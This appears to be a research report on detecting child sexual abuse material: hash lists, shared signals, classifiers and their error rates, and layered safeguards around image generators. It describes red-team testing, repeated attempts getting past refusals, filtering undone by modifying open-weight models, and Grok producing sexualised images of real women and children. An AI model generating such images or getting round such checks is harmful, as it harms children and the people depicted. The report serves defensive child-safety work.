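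Discord had made the entry itself, so the mistake affected only one service. If it had shared the hashes, every recipient that closed accounts automatically could have repeated the mistake. Such errors are easy to make with video because tools such as PhotoDNA for Video hash individual frames, and an illegal video can contain many frames that show nothing illegal. List-keepers can reduce the risk by checking which frames they add, and companies can reduce it by requiring a person to review the match before they close an account.

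Correcting an entry depends on who controls it. Organisation B in the Dutch study lets members dispute a hash and ask for a new review. In Lantern, only the company that uploaded a signal can delete it. Members deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, but some had reached the end of their retention period. The Tech Coalition keeps only the type of each deleted signal and the date of its removal, so nobody can tell from its records how many were mistakes.

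Deleting a hash does not reopen the accounts that other companies closed because of it. The consultancy BSR assessed Lantern before its launch, and its *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment* warned that users might receive no explanation and have no way to appeal, and that companies might be slow to restore accounts or delete the signal. Grimm found that Meta reversed 3.1 percent of its content takedowns for child exploitation in 2023, while Pinterest reversed 12.8 percent of its account closures. These figures don't measure how many of the mistakes began with a list entry.

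Outsiders can do little to find errors before they cause harm. Ofcom notes that a hash database can be difficult or impossible to scrutinise when the underlying files are illegal to possess. Companies that receive only hashes face much the same problem until they find a match. BSR recommended that the Tech Coalition look into third-party audits and access for trusted researchers as Lantern matures. It cited GIFCT as an example of openness. When civil society groups criticised GIFCT's database, GIFCT consulted them and published detailed transparency reports, which BSR credits with helping to win their trust.

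List-keepers and members defend the system on several grounds. Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, argues in *Separating fact from fiction* (2026) that hash matching is a tried and tested technique. He says that no single method is perfect but several together can cover one another's gaps, and that there must be "robust redress mechanisms for false positives". He also says that when an image's hash is in the database, "we know" that it shows child sexual abuse. This is true only if the entry is correct and, with a perceptual hash, the match is not accidental.

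The Tech Coalition's main answer is manual review. BSR found that most participants checked Lantern signals by hand but that others might act on them automatically. The coalition responded with a plan that commits members to reviewing every signal from another company before acting on it. Its report for 2025 states that 30 of the 31 members completed that year's training and compliance review, and that the other joined in late December. If members keep to the rule, a harmless frame like the one at Discord would reach a reviewer before anyone lost an account. But the reviewer must have the authority to reject the match, and must know that harmless pictures can be listed because they belong to a series or come from a video.

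### Why small companies join late

A company needs both hashing software and a list to match against, and not every supplier provides both. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, describes the options. The Tech Coalition can sublicense PhotoDNA to eligible companies, including non-members, through a free programme called Pathways. Thorn, a US non-profit, offers Safer, which matches files against a library of known material and includes classifiers. Adoption is incomplete even among committed companies. In the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*, 37 of the 57 members that answered a survey said they used PhotoDNA, though some of the others may use a different hash.

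ROOST, an organisation that develops free safety software, argues in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that many companies want to detect CSAM but lack the tools. It describes scarce documentation, opaque procedures for getting access, and classifiers that many firms cannot afford. ROOST has an interest in this explanation because it makes such tools. A company with no legal duty to search may also prefer not to, and free software would not change that. The experience of Wizz, a social app for young people, gives ROOST's view some support. Wizz set up reporting to NCMEC and improved its detection during a Pathways pilot in 2025, then joined the Tech Coalition as a full member.

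Incompatible formats cause further delay, especially with video. If two companies use different kinds of video hash, neither can use the other's list directly. The Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* describes a project that the Coalition began with NCMEC, Meta and Google in 2022 to close this gap. A hash cannot be converted to another format, so computing the new hash requires the original file. NCMEC can do this for files it has kept, but a company that holds only the hashes cannot.

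### What companies can share when every image is new

The IWF adds confirmed AI-generated images to its hash list. NCMEC offers companies a separate list of such images, alongside its main list and a third list of exploitative images that may not meet the legal definition. NCMEC staff have categorised more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated CSAM since 2023, but NCMEC has not said how many of them are on its AI-generated list.

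Keeping these images separate makes sense because the legal rules differ. INTERPOL's baseline requires a real child, which excludes wholly synthetic images. The five drawings and animations that Concentrix found had to be removed from NCMEC's main list. A company can use the AI list without treating each match as a photograph of a crime. Keeping the images separate will become harder as generated images look more like photographs. Rottier and colleagues call for classification schemes that distinguish real, synthetic and manipulated material, and for records of how each image was made.

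A list catches only copies of known images, so information about the user can be useful sooner. If an image generator bans someone for repeatedly trying to make CSAM, a social network or file-sharing service could check whether the same person has an account there, even if the generator blocked every image.

Companies have barely begun to use Lantern in this way. They shared 5,641 AI-related signals in 2025, up from 327 in 2024. Social media companies shared all of the 2025 signals, which were all web addresses, most commonly links to services that use AI to undress people in photographs. App stores and search engines can act on such links, but the links do not help an image generator judge its own outputs. Lantern also received 32,729 keywords and AI prompts, which the Tech Coalition counts together. The Tech Coalition plans a 2026 working group for companies that offer AI services.

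Account signals from AI companies would need careful handling. A signal about a refused request may rest on one company's reading of a few words, whereas several analysts may have confirmed the image behind a hash. Some of the users will be children. In a 2025 review of AI-related signals for the Tech Coalition, BSR observed that minors are more likely to be the offenders in such cases. When a signal concerns a minor who appears to be the perpetrator, Lantern now requires companies to take extra steps to verify the grounds for sharing, and the coalition limits who receives the signal.

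Companies can also share tools for judging new images. Google and Thorn already offer classifiers to other companies, and OpenAI joined them in November 2026. ROOST's free program Coop supplies the parts a small company needs around a classifier, including review queues, an appeals process and a connection to NCMEC's reporting system. A shared classifier can let a company benefit from what its developers learned from illegal images, even though the company may not hold any. The classifier's mistakes are shared too, and they are harder to correct than a wrong hash, which a list-keeper can delete. If a classifier misjudges a certain kind of innocent picture, its developer has to retrain it, and until then every company that uses it can make the same error.

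## Recognising images nobody has seen before

Software has to assess what a picture shows when there is no earlier copy to match it against. Some developers train a classifier directly on confirmed CSAM. Others avoid that material and combine a model that detects nudity with one that estimates age. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes these as the two main approaches in the industry and adds that an engineer choosing a product typically cannot find out which one the vendor used.

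### Training on confirmed material

A developer can train a classifier directly on images that analysts have confirmed as CSAM, along with many innocent ones, adjusting the model until its scores separate the two groups. Developers can use less illegal material by starting with a general network, trained on lawful pictures, that turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. A much smaller model then learns to sort the embeddings. Pictures of the same kind of scene tend to get similar embeddings even when their patterns of light and dark differ, so a classifier can recognise a new image that a perceptual hash would miss.

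Hive, a content moderation company, offers a classifier of this type with Thorn. According to Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the company computes a picture's embedding, permanently deletes the picture and classifies only the embedding, so it never stores CSAM. Hive's *CSAM Detection API Reference* lists three classes, pornography, CSAM and other, whose scores add up to 1. In its example of an illegal image, CSAM scores 0.98 and the other two score 0.01 each.

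A separate class for pornography makes sense because lawful adult images are among the hardest to tell apart from CSAM. But the class scores add up to a fixed total, so a higher score for pornography leaves less for CSAM. An ambiguous image might score 0.50 for pornography and 0.45 for CSAM. An operator that acts only on the highest-scoring class would let this image through, so the cut-off should apply to the CSAM score itself.

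A classifier trained this way is most likely to miss kinds of CSAM that were rare among its training examples, and to wrongly flag lawful pictures that resemble those examples, such as pornography with young-looking adults.

### Combining nudity and age

A proxy flags an image when one model detects nudity and another estimates that the person is under 18, so a miss by either model makes the proxy miss the image. Suppose the nudity detector recognises 95 percent of the relevant images and the age estimator identifies a minor in 90 percent. If their errors are unrelated, the proxy catches 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 percent, which is worse than either model alone.

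This calculation assumes that every illegal image gives both models something to detect, but some illegal images do not. François and colleagues point out that a model trained on real CSAM can recognise a broader range of indicators than a proxy can. Better nudity detection or age estimation would not close this gap, because the proxy looks only for those two features and the legal definition does not depend on them alone.

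The proxy's false alarms come from two sources. One is error in estimating age, which matters most for adults who look young. If a service holds 100,000 lawful nude images of adults and the estimator misclassifies 5 percent of them as minors, the proxy raises 5,000 false alarms, even with a perfect nudity detector. The other is that an image can show a nude child without being sexual, so false alarms occur even when both models are right. A family photo of a toddler in the bath, for example, is not ordinarily sexual. A classifier trained directly can learn this difference if its innocent examples include such photos, but a proxy cannot represent it.

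An image generator that forbids all nudity does not need the age estimator, because it can block every output that the nudity detector flags. This avoids false alarms caused by age errors. The generator still needs another check for illegal images that the nudity detector does not flag.

### Who may build them

Almost any company can build a proxy, because it can train both models on lawful pictures. Training on CSAM requires help from an organisation that is legally allowed to hold it. A 2022 research funding call on CORDIS, the European Union's research portal, asked applicants to develop classifiers with police and INHOPE hotlines. Because the material is illegal, the data had to come from law enforcement or be assembled mainly in cooperation with it. The call also asked for tools that could first be trained on general tasks such as recognising objects, partly to reduce exposure to the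 illegal images.

The law therefore makes a proxy easy to build but hard to evaluate. Its developer can count false alarms on lawful pictures, but measuring how much CSAM it misses requires images that the developer cannot legally possess. A classifier trained on confirmed images is harder to build, because few companies have partners that can supply them, but those partners can also help to test it.

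### Google's and Thorn's classifiers

François and colleagues count fewer than five commercially available classifiers for novel CSAM. Google's Content Safety API and Thorn's Safer make up the overwhelming majority of the third-party classifiers that platforms have disclosed in regulatory filings, congressional testimony and transparency reports.

Google's tool assigns each image or video a priority for human review. OpenAI explains in its developer guide that a higher priority means the item is more likely to contain CSAM. This ranking suits a social network whose reviewers work through a queue. An output filter has to decide within seconds whether to release a picture, so its operator must choose which priority levels to block.

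Safer includes classifiers for images and video, as well as signals for exploitation in text. Thorn markets the image and video classifier to generative AI companies for use on training data, user submissions and model outputs. OpenAI, one such customer, said in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that it ran Thorn's classifier on content uploaded to its products. OpenAI's general moderation tool could not have replaced the classifier, because the tool's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text.

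A company choosing between Google and Thorn has little evidence for comparing them. Neither publishes a model card, a short document that describes what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it performs poorly. Hive's documentation describes the format of the scores but gives no error rates. François and colleagues list basic questions that a buyer typically cannot answer, such as how much AI-generated CSAM a classifier misses and whether it works as well on video as on still images. They report that organisations routinely give up on child safety tools because they cannot evaluate them or work out how to integrate them.

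Outside tests have also been scarce. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention and Detection* describes itself as the first independent, public evaluation of automated industry tools for protecting children online. REPHRAIN, a British research centre, carried it out at the government's request. It tested five prototypes for encrypted messaging, so it gives no error rates for Google's or Thorn's products. ROOST has since begun its own research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

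### OpenAI's classifier and its model card

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a CSAM classifier along with the first model card for such a classifier (OpenAI, 2026). It announced the classifier in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* and offers it free to organisations it has vetted. To qualify, an organisation must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

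OpenAI developed the classifier in partnership with NCMEC, which let it train and evaluate the model on access-controlled data from past cases, according to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. OpenAI also describes in its model card how it handled duplicates, which matters because the same files reach NCMEC repeatedly. If copies of one image appear in both the training data and the test data, the model can recognise a picture it has already seen, and its score will overstate its performance on new images.

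The classifier has a separate signal for suspected CSAM that may be AI-generated. Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) explains why police and platforms need this signal. Investigators have traditionally given novel material close attention because it may show a child whose abuse nobody has discovered. As generated images multiply, those cases become harder to pick out quickly.

The signal can help rank cases for review but cannot decide them. Thorn warns that a generated image may still depict a real child who is being abused, so investigators cannot simply set it aside. Labelling a photograph as generated is also the more serious mistake, because it could delay help for a child, whereas labelling a generated image as a photograph wastes investigators' time.

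A company checking its own model's outputs gains little from the signal, because it already knows that the model made the picture. The signal is more useful for checking uploads, which may include photographs, generated images and photographs altered with AI.

### Evaluation on stored images and on live uploads

Developers test classifiers offline, on a fixed set of labelled images kept out of training, and online, on images passing through a working service. OpenAI did both. An offline test can measure recall directly because the developer knows which images are CSAM. In an online test, reviewers usually see only the flagged images, so they can tell how many flags were right but not how many illegal images got through.

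In an online evaluation, OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also reported that images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to contain abuse as those flagged by the existing tool.

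These are two ways of expressing the same result. If the old tool flagged 100 images, the new one would flag 52, with the same number of abusive images among them. Each flag is therefore 100/52, or 1.9, times as likely to be right.

The comparison does not show how often either tool was right. The table gives three possibilities for every 100 images the old tool flagged.

| Abusive images found by both tools | False alarms, old tool | False alarms, new tool | Precision, old tool | Precision, new tool |
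|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 47 | 5% | 10% |
| 20 | 80 | 32 | 20% | 38% |
| 50 | 50 | 2 | 50% | 96% |

All three fit the announcement, but they would mean very different workloads for reviewers. The abusive images must be among the new tool's 52 flags, so at most about 52 percent of the old tool's flags can have been correct. OpenAI may have been comparing the new classifier with Thorn's, which it was using on uploads in 2025, but Newsroom America does not name the existing tool.

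That both tools found roughly the same number of abusive images also doesn't show their recall, the share of all such images they found. If users had uploaded 1,000, the claim would be true whether both tools found 950 or both found 400. The comparison used uploaded images, so the improvement may not carry over to generated ones.

### What the partners measured

Three companies that tested the classifier early also reported results, but their percentages measure different things. Fal runs generative image and video models for developers, invideo AI makes video with AI, and SafetyKit sells content moderation software.

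| Tester | Result | Share of what | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| fal | 72% | High-confidence flags | How many reviewers confirmed as novel CSAM |
| invideo AI | One in four | Flagged cases | How many led to a ban |
| SafetyKit | 90% | Cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | How many the classifier detected |

Fal's figure approximates precision, but only for images with high scores, and it would probably fall at a lower cut-off. The other 28 percent may not all have been innocent, because reviewers may have been unable to decide or may have recognised known material. Fal's result is the most encouraging for a generative service, but a reader would need to know whether the flagged images were uploads or outputs before applying it to an output filter.

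The invideo AI result gives only a rough idea of precision, the share of flags that were correct, because a ban is a decision about a user. A company might ban someone for an image that falls short of CSAM, or might not ban a user who uploaded a harmful image in order to report it.

SafetyKit measured recall only on drawings. Its 90 percent figure does not account for false alarms, so a filter that flagged every drawing would have scored 100 percent. The result still matters because a classifier trained only on photographs might do badly on drawings, and an age estimator trained on photographs of faces probably would. A generator that produces cartoons as easily as photographs needs a check that works on both.

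All three companies were OpenAI's partners, and each worked with its own mix of images, so their results are useful examples but not an independent benchmark. A company that has access to the classifier should measure what share of the classifier's flags are correct on its own service before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

### Unequal detection

The most troubling result in the model card is that the main CSAM signal flagged 61.3 percent of the CSAM test images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups in the card.

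The difference is even larger for missed images. The classifier would miss 387 of every 1,000 CSAM images tagged as Black, compared with between 97 and 155 of every 1,000 for the other groups. An image tagged as Black was two and a half to four times as likely to be missed.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 23 to 29 percentage points unless the test set held very few such images. With 100 of them, the margin of error would be about ten points either way. The test cannot show exactly what caused the gap. The training data may have contained too few images of Black children, or lighting and image quality may have differed between groups. Rodriguez and colleagues also note that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance. Two children with the same tag can look very different, so a test by skin tone might give different results.

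No one can tell whether OpenAI's classifier is more biased than its rivals, because their developers have published nothing comparable. Rodriguez and colleagues think similar biases are likely in other classifiers, since researchers have found them in text moderation and image filtering for years. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind*, which reports on work at the University of Bristol, also finds that existing tools often perform worse on victims from underrepresented backgrounds. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on other data, such as CAID, the UK's national database of child abuse images, would probably perform differently.

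Human review cannot close this gap, because reviewers see only what the classifier flags. Besides lowering the cut-off, a company could add a second detector and flag any image that either one flags. If the second detector missed 30 percent of the images tagged as Black, and its errors were independent of the classifier's, the two together would miss about 12 percent of those images (0.387 × 0.30). Real errors are rarely independent, though. A proxy's age estimator, for example, may also work less well on darker skin, in which case the two detectors would often miss the same children.

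The classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, as ROOST notes in its summary of the card. Human analysts, by contrast, find age hardest to judge in older teenagers. A filter's operator therefore cannot assume that cases obvious to people are easy for the software.

Video remains untested. An operator could run an image classifier on individual frames, but each frame would add another chance of a false alarm. With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and 100 frames per video, about 9.5 percent of innocent videos would trigger at least one flag if the errors were independent. Neighbouring frames look alike and tend to produce the same errors, so the true share would be lower, though only a test on video can show by how much.

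### Whether to publish the gaps

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that publishing such gaps protects children. A team that knows its classifier misses certain images can add another check or change its product to reduce the risk, instead of continuing to rely on a filter that fails. Published figures also show developers what to fix and let buyers compare products. Rodriguez and colleagues cite research on other kinds of image recognition in which greater transparency led to less racial bias.

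Companies have several reasons not to publish their results. Rodriguez and colleagues identify fear of criticism and of legal liability as a major obstacle. A company that publishes a recall of 61.3 percent creates a record that it knew about the problem. It has little competitive reason to accept that risk, because the market is small and changing supplier is expensive. François and colleagues add a "tragedy of first movers", in which everyone waits because the first company to publish imperfect results has no rival's figures to compare them with.

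Others object that disclosure could help offenders avoid detection. François and colleagues reply with the computer security principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy, because determined attackers find weaknesses anyway. They recommend several layers of protection, so that one failure does not defeat the whole system. Their argument is stronger for disclosing recall by group, which mainly helps defenders see where to improve, than for disclosing detailed instructions for defeating a particular model, which would mainly help offenders. A model card can include recall by group and omit such instructions.

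The lack of a common benchmark is harder to solve. Developers cannot freely exchange test images, and recall figures from different test sets may not be comparable. François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC or the IWF keep a secure test set. Developers would submit their models to that body without seeing the images, and it would return results by type of content, demographic group and origin. In its card, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent benchmarking.

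Some of these advocates have an interest in the outcome. Mitchell helped propose model cards in 2019, and François is the founding president of ROOST, whose review program Coop supported OpenAI's classifier from its launch. But their argument does not depend on trusting OpenAI. If the company had published only the 48 percent improvement, a buyer would have had no reason to suspect the gap in recall. ROOST is putting pressure on other developers through Coop, which displays a model card for every outside tool it connects to, even when the fields are empty.

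### Why scores fall on unfamiliar images

A classifier can perform well in an offline test and badly on a live service, partly because CSAM is rarer on the live service. The lower base rate reduces precision and also changes what a score means. Suppose half the images in a test set are CSAM, and an image scoring 0.98 has a 98 percent chance of being CSAM. That score is then 49 times as common among CSAM images as among innocent ones. On a service where one image in 1,000 is CSAM, there are 999 innocent images for each illegal one, so the chance that an image with the same score is CSAM falls to 49 in 1,048, or about 5 percent.

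Changes in the pictures themselves are harder to correct for. A classifier learns whatever features separate its training examples, including some that have nothing to do with abuse. If many of the confirmed images are old photographs, blur or poor lighting may raise the score. A sharp, well-lit new image can then score lower, even though a person would immediately recognise what it shows. The same problem can cause false alarms. If most of the generated images in the training data are CSAM and most of the innocent images are photographs, the model may treat the smooth look of a generated picture as evidence of abuse and flag harmless generated portraits.

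A classifier has to give every picture a score between 0 and 1, and it can give a score near 0 to an illegal image unlike any in its training data. The score therefore doesn't reliably show when the classifier is wrong about an unfamiliar image. A hash list is easier to interpret, because a missing match means only that no listed image was close enough.

New generators will probably affect OpenAI's two signals differently. As generated images come to look more like photographs, a CSAM signal trained partly on photographs may work better on them. The signal for AI origin is likely to become less reliable, because it depends on differences between generated images and photographs.

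Keeping either signal up to date requires new examples, which arrive late. Somebody has to create the illegal images, a service has to detect them, and analysts have to confirm them before a developer can train on them under controlled access. A filter is therefore weakest soon after a new generator appears. The European funding call requested tools that could learn from users' feedback, preferably without retraining, which would shorten the delay. But feedback on flagged images mostly helps reduce false alarms, because users don't see the images the filter missed.

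When a company updates its image generator, it can run the existing filter on a large set of harmless outputs from the new version to see whether false alarms have increased. It cannot generate illegal images to check whether the filter also misses more of them, because in the US it is illegal to test a model by trying to make it produce CSAM.

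## Placing checks around a generative model

No classifier catches every new abuse image, so companies that run generative models add other checks around the output filter. They can search the training data and users' uploaded pictures and written requests. They can also train the model to refuse and act on an account's history. Most of these checks reuse hashes, classifiers and keyword lists from older services, but companies that run generative models have some advantages that social networks lack.

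### What the operator of a generator can do

The operator of an image generator knows what the user asked for, whereas a social network receives files that other people have made, usually with no explanation of what they are for. The operator's software can also inspect each image before anyone sees it and withhold a doubtful one without accusing anybody. If it withholds a picture wrongly, the user loses a few seconds and asks for something else, while someone whose family photo is wrongly flagged by a social network may lose an account and become the subject of a police report. The operator can therefore withhold images on much weaker evidence than it would need for a ban or a report.

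This advantage lasts only if the company keeps those decisions separate. OpenAI bans users who upload CSAM or ask its models to make it, and reports them to NCMEC. Its experts review a case only after a classifier has flagged it. If a company reported everything its filter withheld, it would accuse a user each time the filter raised a false alarm.

### Training data

A developer can search its training data with hash lists and classifiers before it trains a model, though both methods miss some images. According to *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026), Runway, which makes AI video generators, uses both, along with language models, to keep sexual content involving adults or minors out of its training data. Amazon's many reports to the CyberTipline in 2025 came from a search of this kind.

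Even a perfect search of the training data for CSAM would not remove a model's ability to produce it. Image generators can combine things they learned separately, so a model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut riding a horse. Similarly, a model that has learned to depict children and sexual content may combine the two without having seen an abuse image. To prevent this through the training data alone, a developer also has to remove either the images of children or the sexual content. Thorn and other child safety organisations recommend keeping images of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content.

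In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested how well it works to remove images of children from training data. They first compared more than 20 automated ways of finding children in captioned images. The best method found 94 percent of the images that showed children. If 5 percent of a billion training images showed children, it would miss three million of them.

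They then trained image models from scratch on filtered versions of two public collections. They could not lawfully test whether the models would produce CSAM, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, and asked human raters whether the generated pictures showed one. They measured difficulty as the smallest number of requests that brings the chance of at least one success up to a chosen level. If each request succeeds independently with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n requests is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

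After filtering, a user needed at most 12 requests to get the picture with high probability, only a few more than with an unfiltered model. If "high" means 95 percent, 12 requests correspond to a success rate of about 22 percent per request. Filtering also made the children in the pictures look at least six years older. But people who could modify the model could undo the protection, even when the filtering had been perfect. Filtering therefore offers no lasting protection for an open-weight model, and the operator of a closed model still needs the later checks.

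The filtering also made the models worse at drawing playgrounds and less likely to show a young woman when asked for a woman or a mother. Removing sexual content, as Runway does, would probably affect ordinary users less, but sexual content is harder to define and therefore to detect. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2, an open-weight image generator, removed the training images that a classifier had rated most likely to be sexual, but other researchers later showed that the model could still produce explicit pictures. An earlier team removed all pictures of people, and its model then drew no people. This is effective, but most customers would have no use for such a model.

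The figure of 12 requests applies to glasses, which are common and easy to add to almost any face. Sexual content might combine with images of children more or less readily, and nobody can lawfully test this. The 94 percent detection rate does not depend on the choice of substitute, and by itself shows that a developer cannot count on removing every child from a very large dataset.

### Uploaded images

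OpenAI compares uploads with hashes from Thorn's library and from its own child safety team, and Runway uses both hashes and a CSAM classifier to scan everything users supply. These checks catch an existing abuse image that someone wants the model to edit or describe.

Hash lists and image classifiers let through an ordinary photograph of a child that someone wants to turn into abuse imagery. The photograph is lawful, so a social network would be right to accept it. On a generator, the danger lies in the requested edit, which these checks don't take into account. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a check that analyses the uploaded image and the request together to find malicious edits.

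An operator can also adopt a simpler rule and refuse any edit that makes a person who looks under 18 appear less clothed. This would still require estimating age, and the estimates would still be wrong for some young-looking adults. But a mistake here would only block an edit, while the same mistake on a social network might lead to the user losing their account.

### The request

The simplest check on a request is a list of forbidden words. OpenAI advises developers to consider blocking keywords and web addresses related to CSAM, and refers them to the IWF for guidance. Like a hash list, a keyword list catches only what somebody has already put on it. It also blocks innocent requests that contain a listed word, such as a charity's request for a poster about preventing abuse.

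A language model can judge a whole sentence, so it can more often tell the charity's request from a harmful one. OpenAI runs such a check before a request reaches its image model. The check can still misjudge vague or unusual wording, and a mild request can lead to a prohibited picture.

Stopping a request early prevents the illegal image from being made, whereas an output filter can only inspect an image after the company's own computers have made it. Checking the text of a request also takes far less computing than generating an image.

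### The model's own refusal

In a chat product, a language model usually sits between the user and the image generator. It reads the conversation and decides whether to pass the request on, and its developer trains it to decline harmful requests. Older moderation systems have no equivalent, because the software that stores photos for a social network makes no judgement about them. The language model can consider what a user said ten messages earlier, which a check on only the latest request would miss. But training only makes refusal likely, so the model may decline a request once and accept it another time.

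Before releasing its first image generator built into GPT-4o, OpenAI (2025) had outside testers try to get prohibited images from it. OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test, which measured how often the system avoided producing prohibited images and how often it avoided refusing requests it should have accepted. Both measures are needed because a system that refused every request would score perfectly on the first.

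Each added check stops more harmful requests but also more innocent ones. Suppose the request check, the model's refusal and the output filter each stop 90 percent of harmful requests and wrongly stop 2 percent of innocent ones. If their errors were independent, one harmful request in 1,000 would get through, and nearly 6 percent of innocent requests would fail. In practice the errors overlap. A request worded mildly enough to pass the request check is also more likely to get past the model, because both work from the words. The output filter's errors are more independent because it examines the picture.

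### The finished output

The output check has to use a classifier. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in 2026, OpenAI uses what it calls a safety reasoning model, trained to assess the content of an image and the intention behind a request. The model checks the inputs before generation and the image before the user sees it.

OpenAI tested the whole system with requests it had written to produce prohibited images. Each request led to a harmless image, a block, or a prohibited image that the user would have seen. The table compares the two models in the release, Sunburst and Flare, with the previous version.

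| Requests | Model | Harmless picture | Blocked | Prohibited picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| All categories | Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| All categories | Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Sexual | Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Sexual | Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

The fall from 2.07 to 0.52 percent in the sexual category probably rests on very few pictures. The percentages fit a test of 193 sexual requests, in which the old version produced four prohibited pictures and Sunburst produced one. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in the share of prohibited pictures shown. With one failure in 193, Sunburst's true rate could be close to 3 percent.

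Safety also depended far more on blocking for sexual requests than for the others. In most categories, the models usually produced an acceptable picture in response to a bad request, so a blocking failure would often have done no harm. In the sexual category, they did so only about one time in ten. The published figures do not separate blocking before an image was generated from blocking afterwards, so the output filter's own effect cannot be measured from them.

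Several other results that matter for child safety are missing. The sexual category includes adults, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for minors, although it runs additional evaluations for them. It also doesn't report how often the system refused innocent requests, which its 2025 evaluation measured. Software labelled the pictures, and OpenAI acknowledges that some labels may be wrong. If the software missed the same prohibited pictures as the filter, those pictures would count as harmless. OpenAI has since released a newer version, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

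Less evidence is available for video. Runway describes its safeguards in detail but publishes no error rates. It sent 516 reports to the CyberTipline in 2025, after staff had reviewed every flagged item, but that count does not measure what the checks missed. McDowell adds that more content will soon be generated in real time. A filter that waits for a finished video cannot protect a user who watches it as the model generates it, so the operator would have to check the video in short pieces and delay each one slightly.

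### Watermarks and provenance records

A company can also mark the images it releases so that others can recognise them later. OpenAI records where an image came from in the file's metadata, using an industry standard called C2PA. It also embeds SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark. The metadata can hold more detail, but a file may lose it when somebody converts or copies the picture. OpenAI adds the watermark to make the marking more durable, because it is part of the picture itself.

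These marks don't prevent abuse, but they help when an image gets past the filter and reaches a social network or the police. A mark is a better clue to an image's origin than a classifier's prediction. It can also lead investigators to the company whose model made the image, which may have a record of the request.

A mark shows that a company's software produced the file, but not that the scene is wholly invented. An AI-edited photograph of a real child can carry the same mark as a fully generated image. A missing mark shows even less, because ordinary photographs have none, and neither do images from many models that people run themselves.

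### The account's history

Checks on individual requests can miss a user who keeps trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.52 percent chance of producing a prohibited picture, the rate in OpenAI's sexual category, the formula that Creţu and colleagues used gives about a 5 percent chance of at least one such picture in ten attempts and about 41 percent in a hundred. But OpenAI's system blocked 89 percent of requests in that category, so ten attempts would leave about nine blocks in the account's history. An operator that reviews or suspends an account after a few blocks keeps the risk near 5 percent.

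An operator can also use the history to find patterns across doubtful requests that were each too vague to justify a ban. It can respond in stages, starting with a warning and a limit on further requests. OpenAI's guide for developers suggests both measures.

The account check depends on knowing who the user is. When another company builds an app on OpenAI's models, OpenAI may know only the app's developer. It therefore asks developers to send a stable code for each user, made by hashing an email address or username. This lets OpenAI trace misuse to an individual without learning the address or username, and makes it less likely that one user's behaviour will interrupt the whole app. OpenAI notifies developers of users who try to make CSAM, and bans developers who fail to stop a persistent pattern of such attempts.

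Several flags on one account are not always independent evidence. A classifier that misjudges one medical illustration will probably misjudge the next, so an illustrator who draws children for a hospital could have many images blocked while doing nothing wrong. A person should review the blocked items before the company closes the account. Counting flags also misses people who get past the filter on their first attempt or return with a new account.

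### Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X got Grok, a chatbot made by X's sister company xAI, to produce a very large number of sexualised pictures of real women and children. People could use Grok inside X, through a separate app and website, or by mentioning a public account that replied with a picture anyone could see.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under Canada's federal privacy law, gives the sequence of events. The public account became able to generate images in March 2025 and to edit them about a month later. On 23 and 24 December, X added a button that let users edit pictures in other people's posts. On 28 December, the companies began investigating sexualised images, and the account posted an apology for a picture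 of two young girls.

Use then grew sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reported that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The newspaper estimated that at least 41 percent were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that 65 percent were sexualised images of men, women or children.

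The Center also estimated that Grok had produced more than 23,000 sexualised images of children, scaling up from 101 found in a random sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone could put the true total anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle (2026) calls all of these images CSAM in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. The estimate does not support that, because the Center counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and many such pictures would fall outside the legal definition.

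A classifier trained to recognise CSAM, or a simple nudity detector, might have let many of these pictures through. To stop them, an operator needs a rule against any sexualised picture of an apparent child, and a classifier that enforces it.

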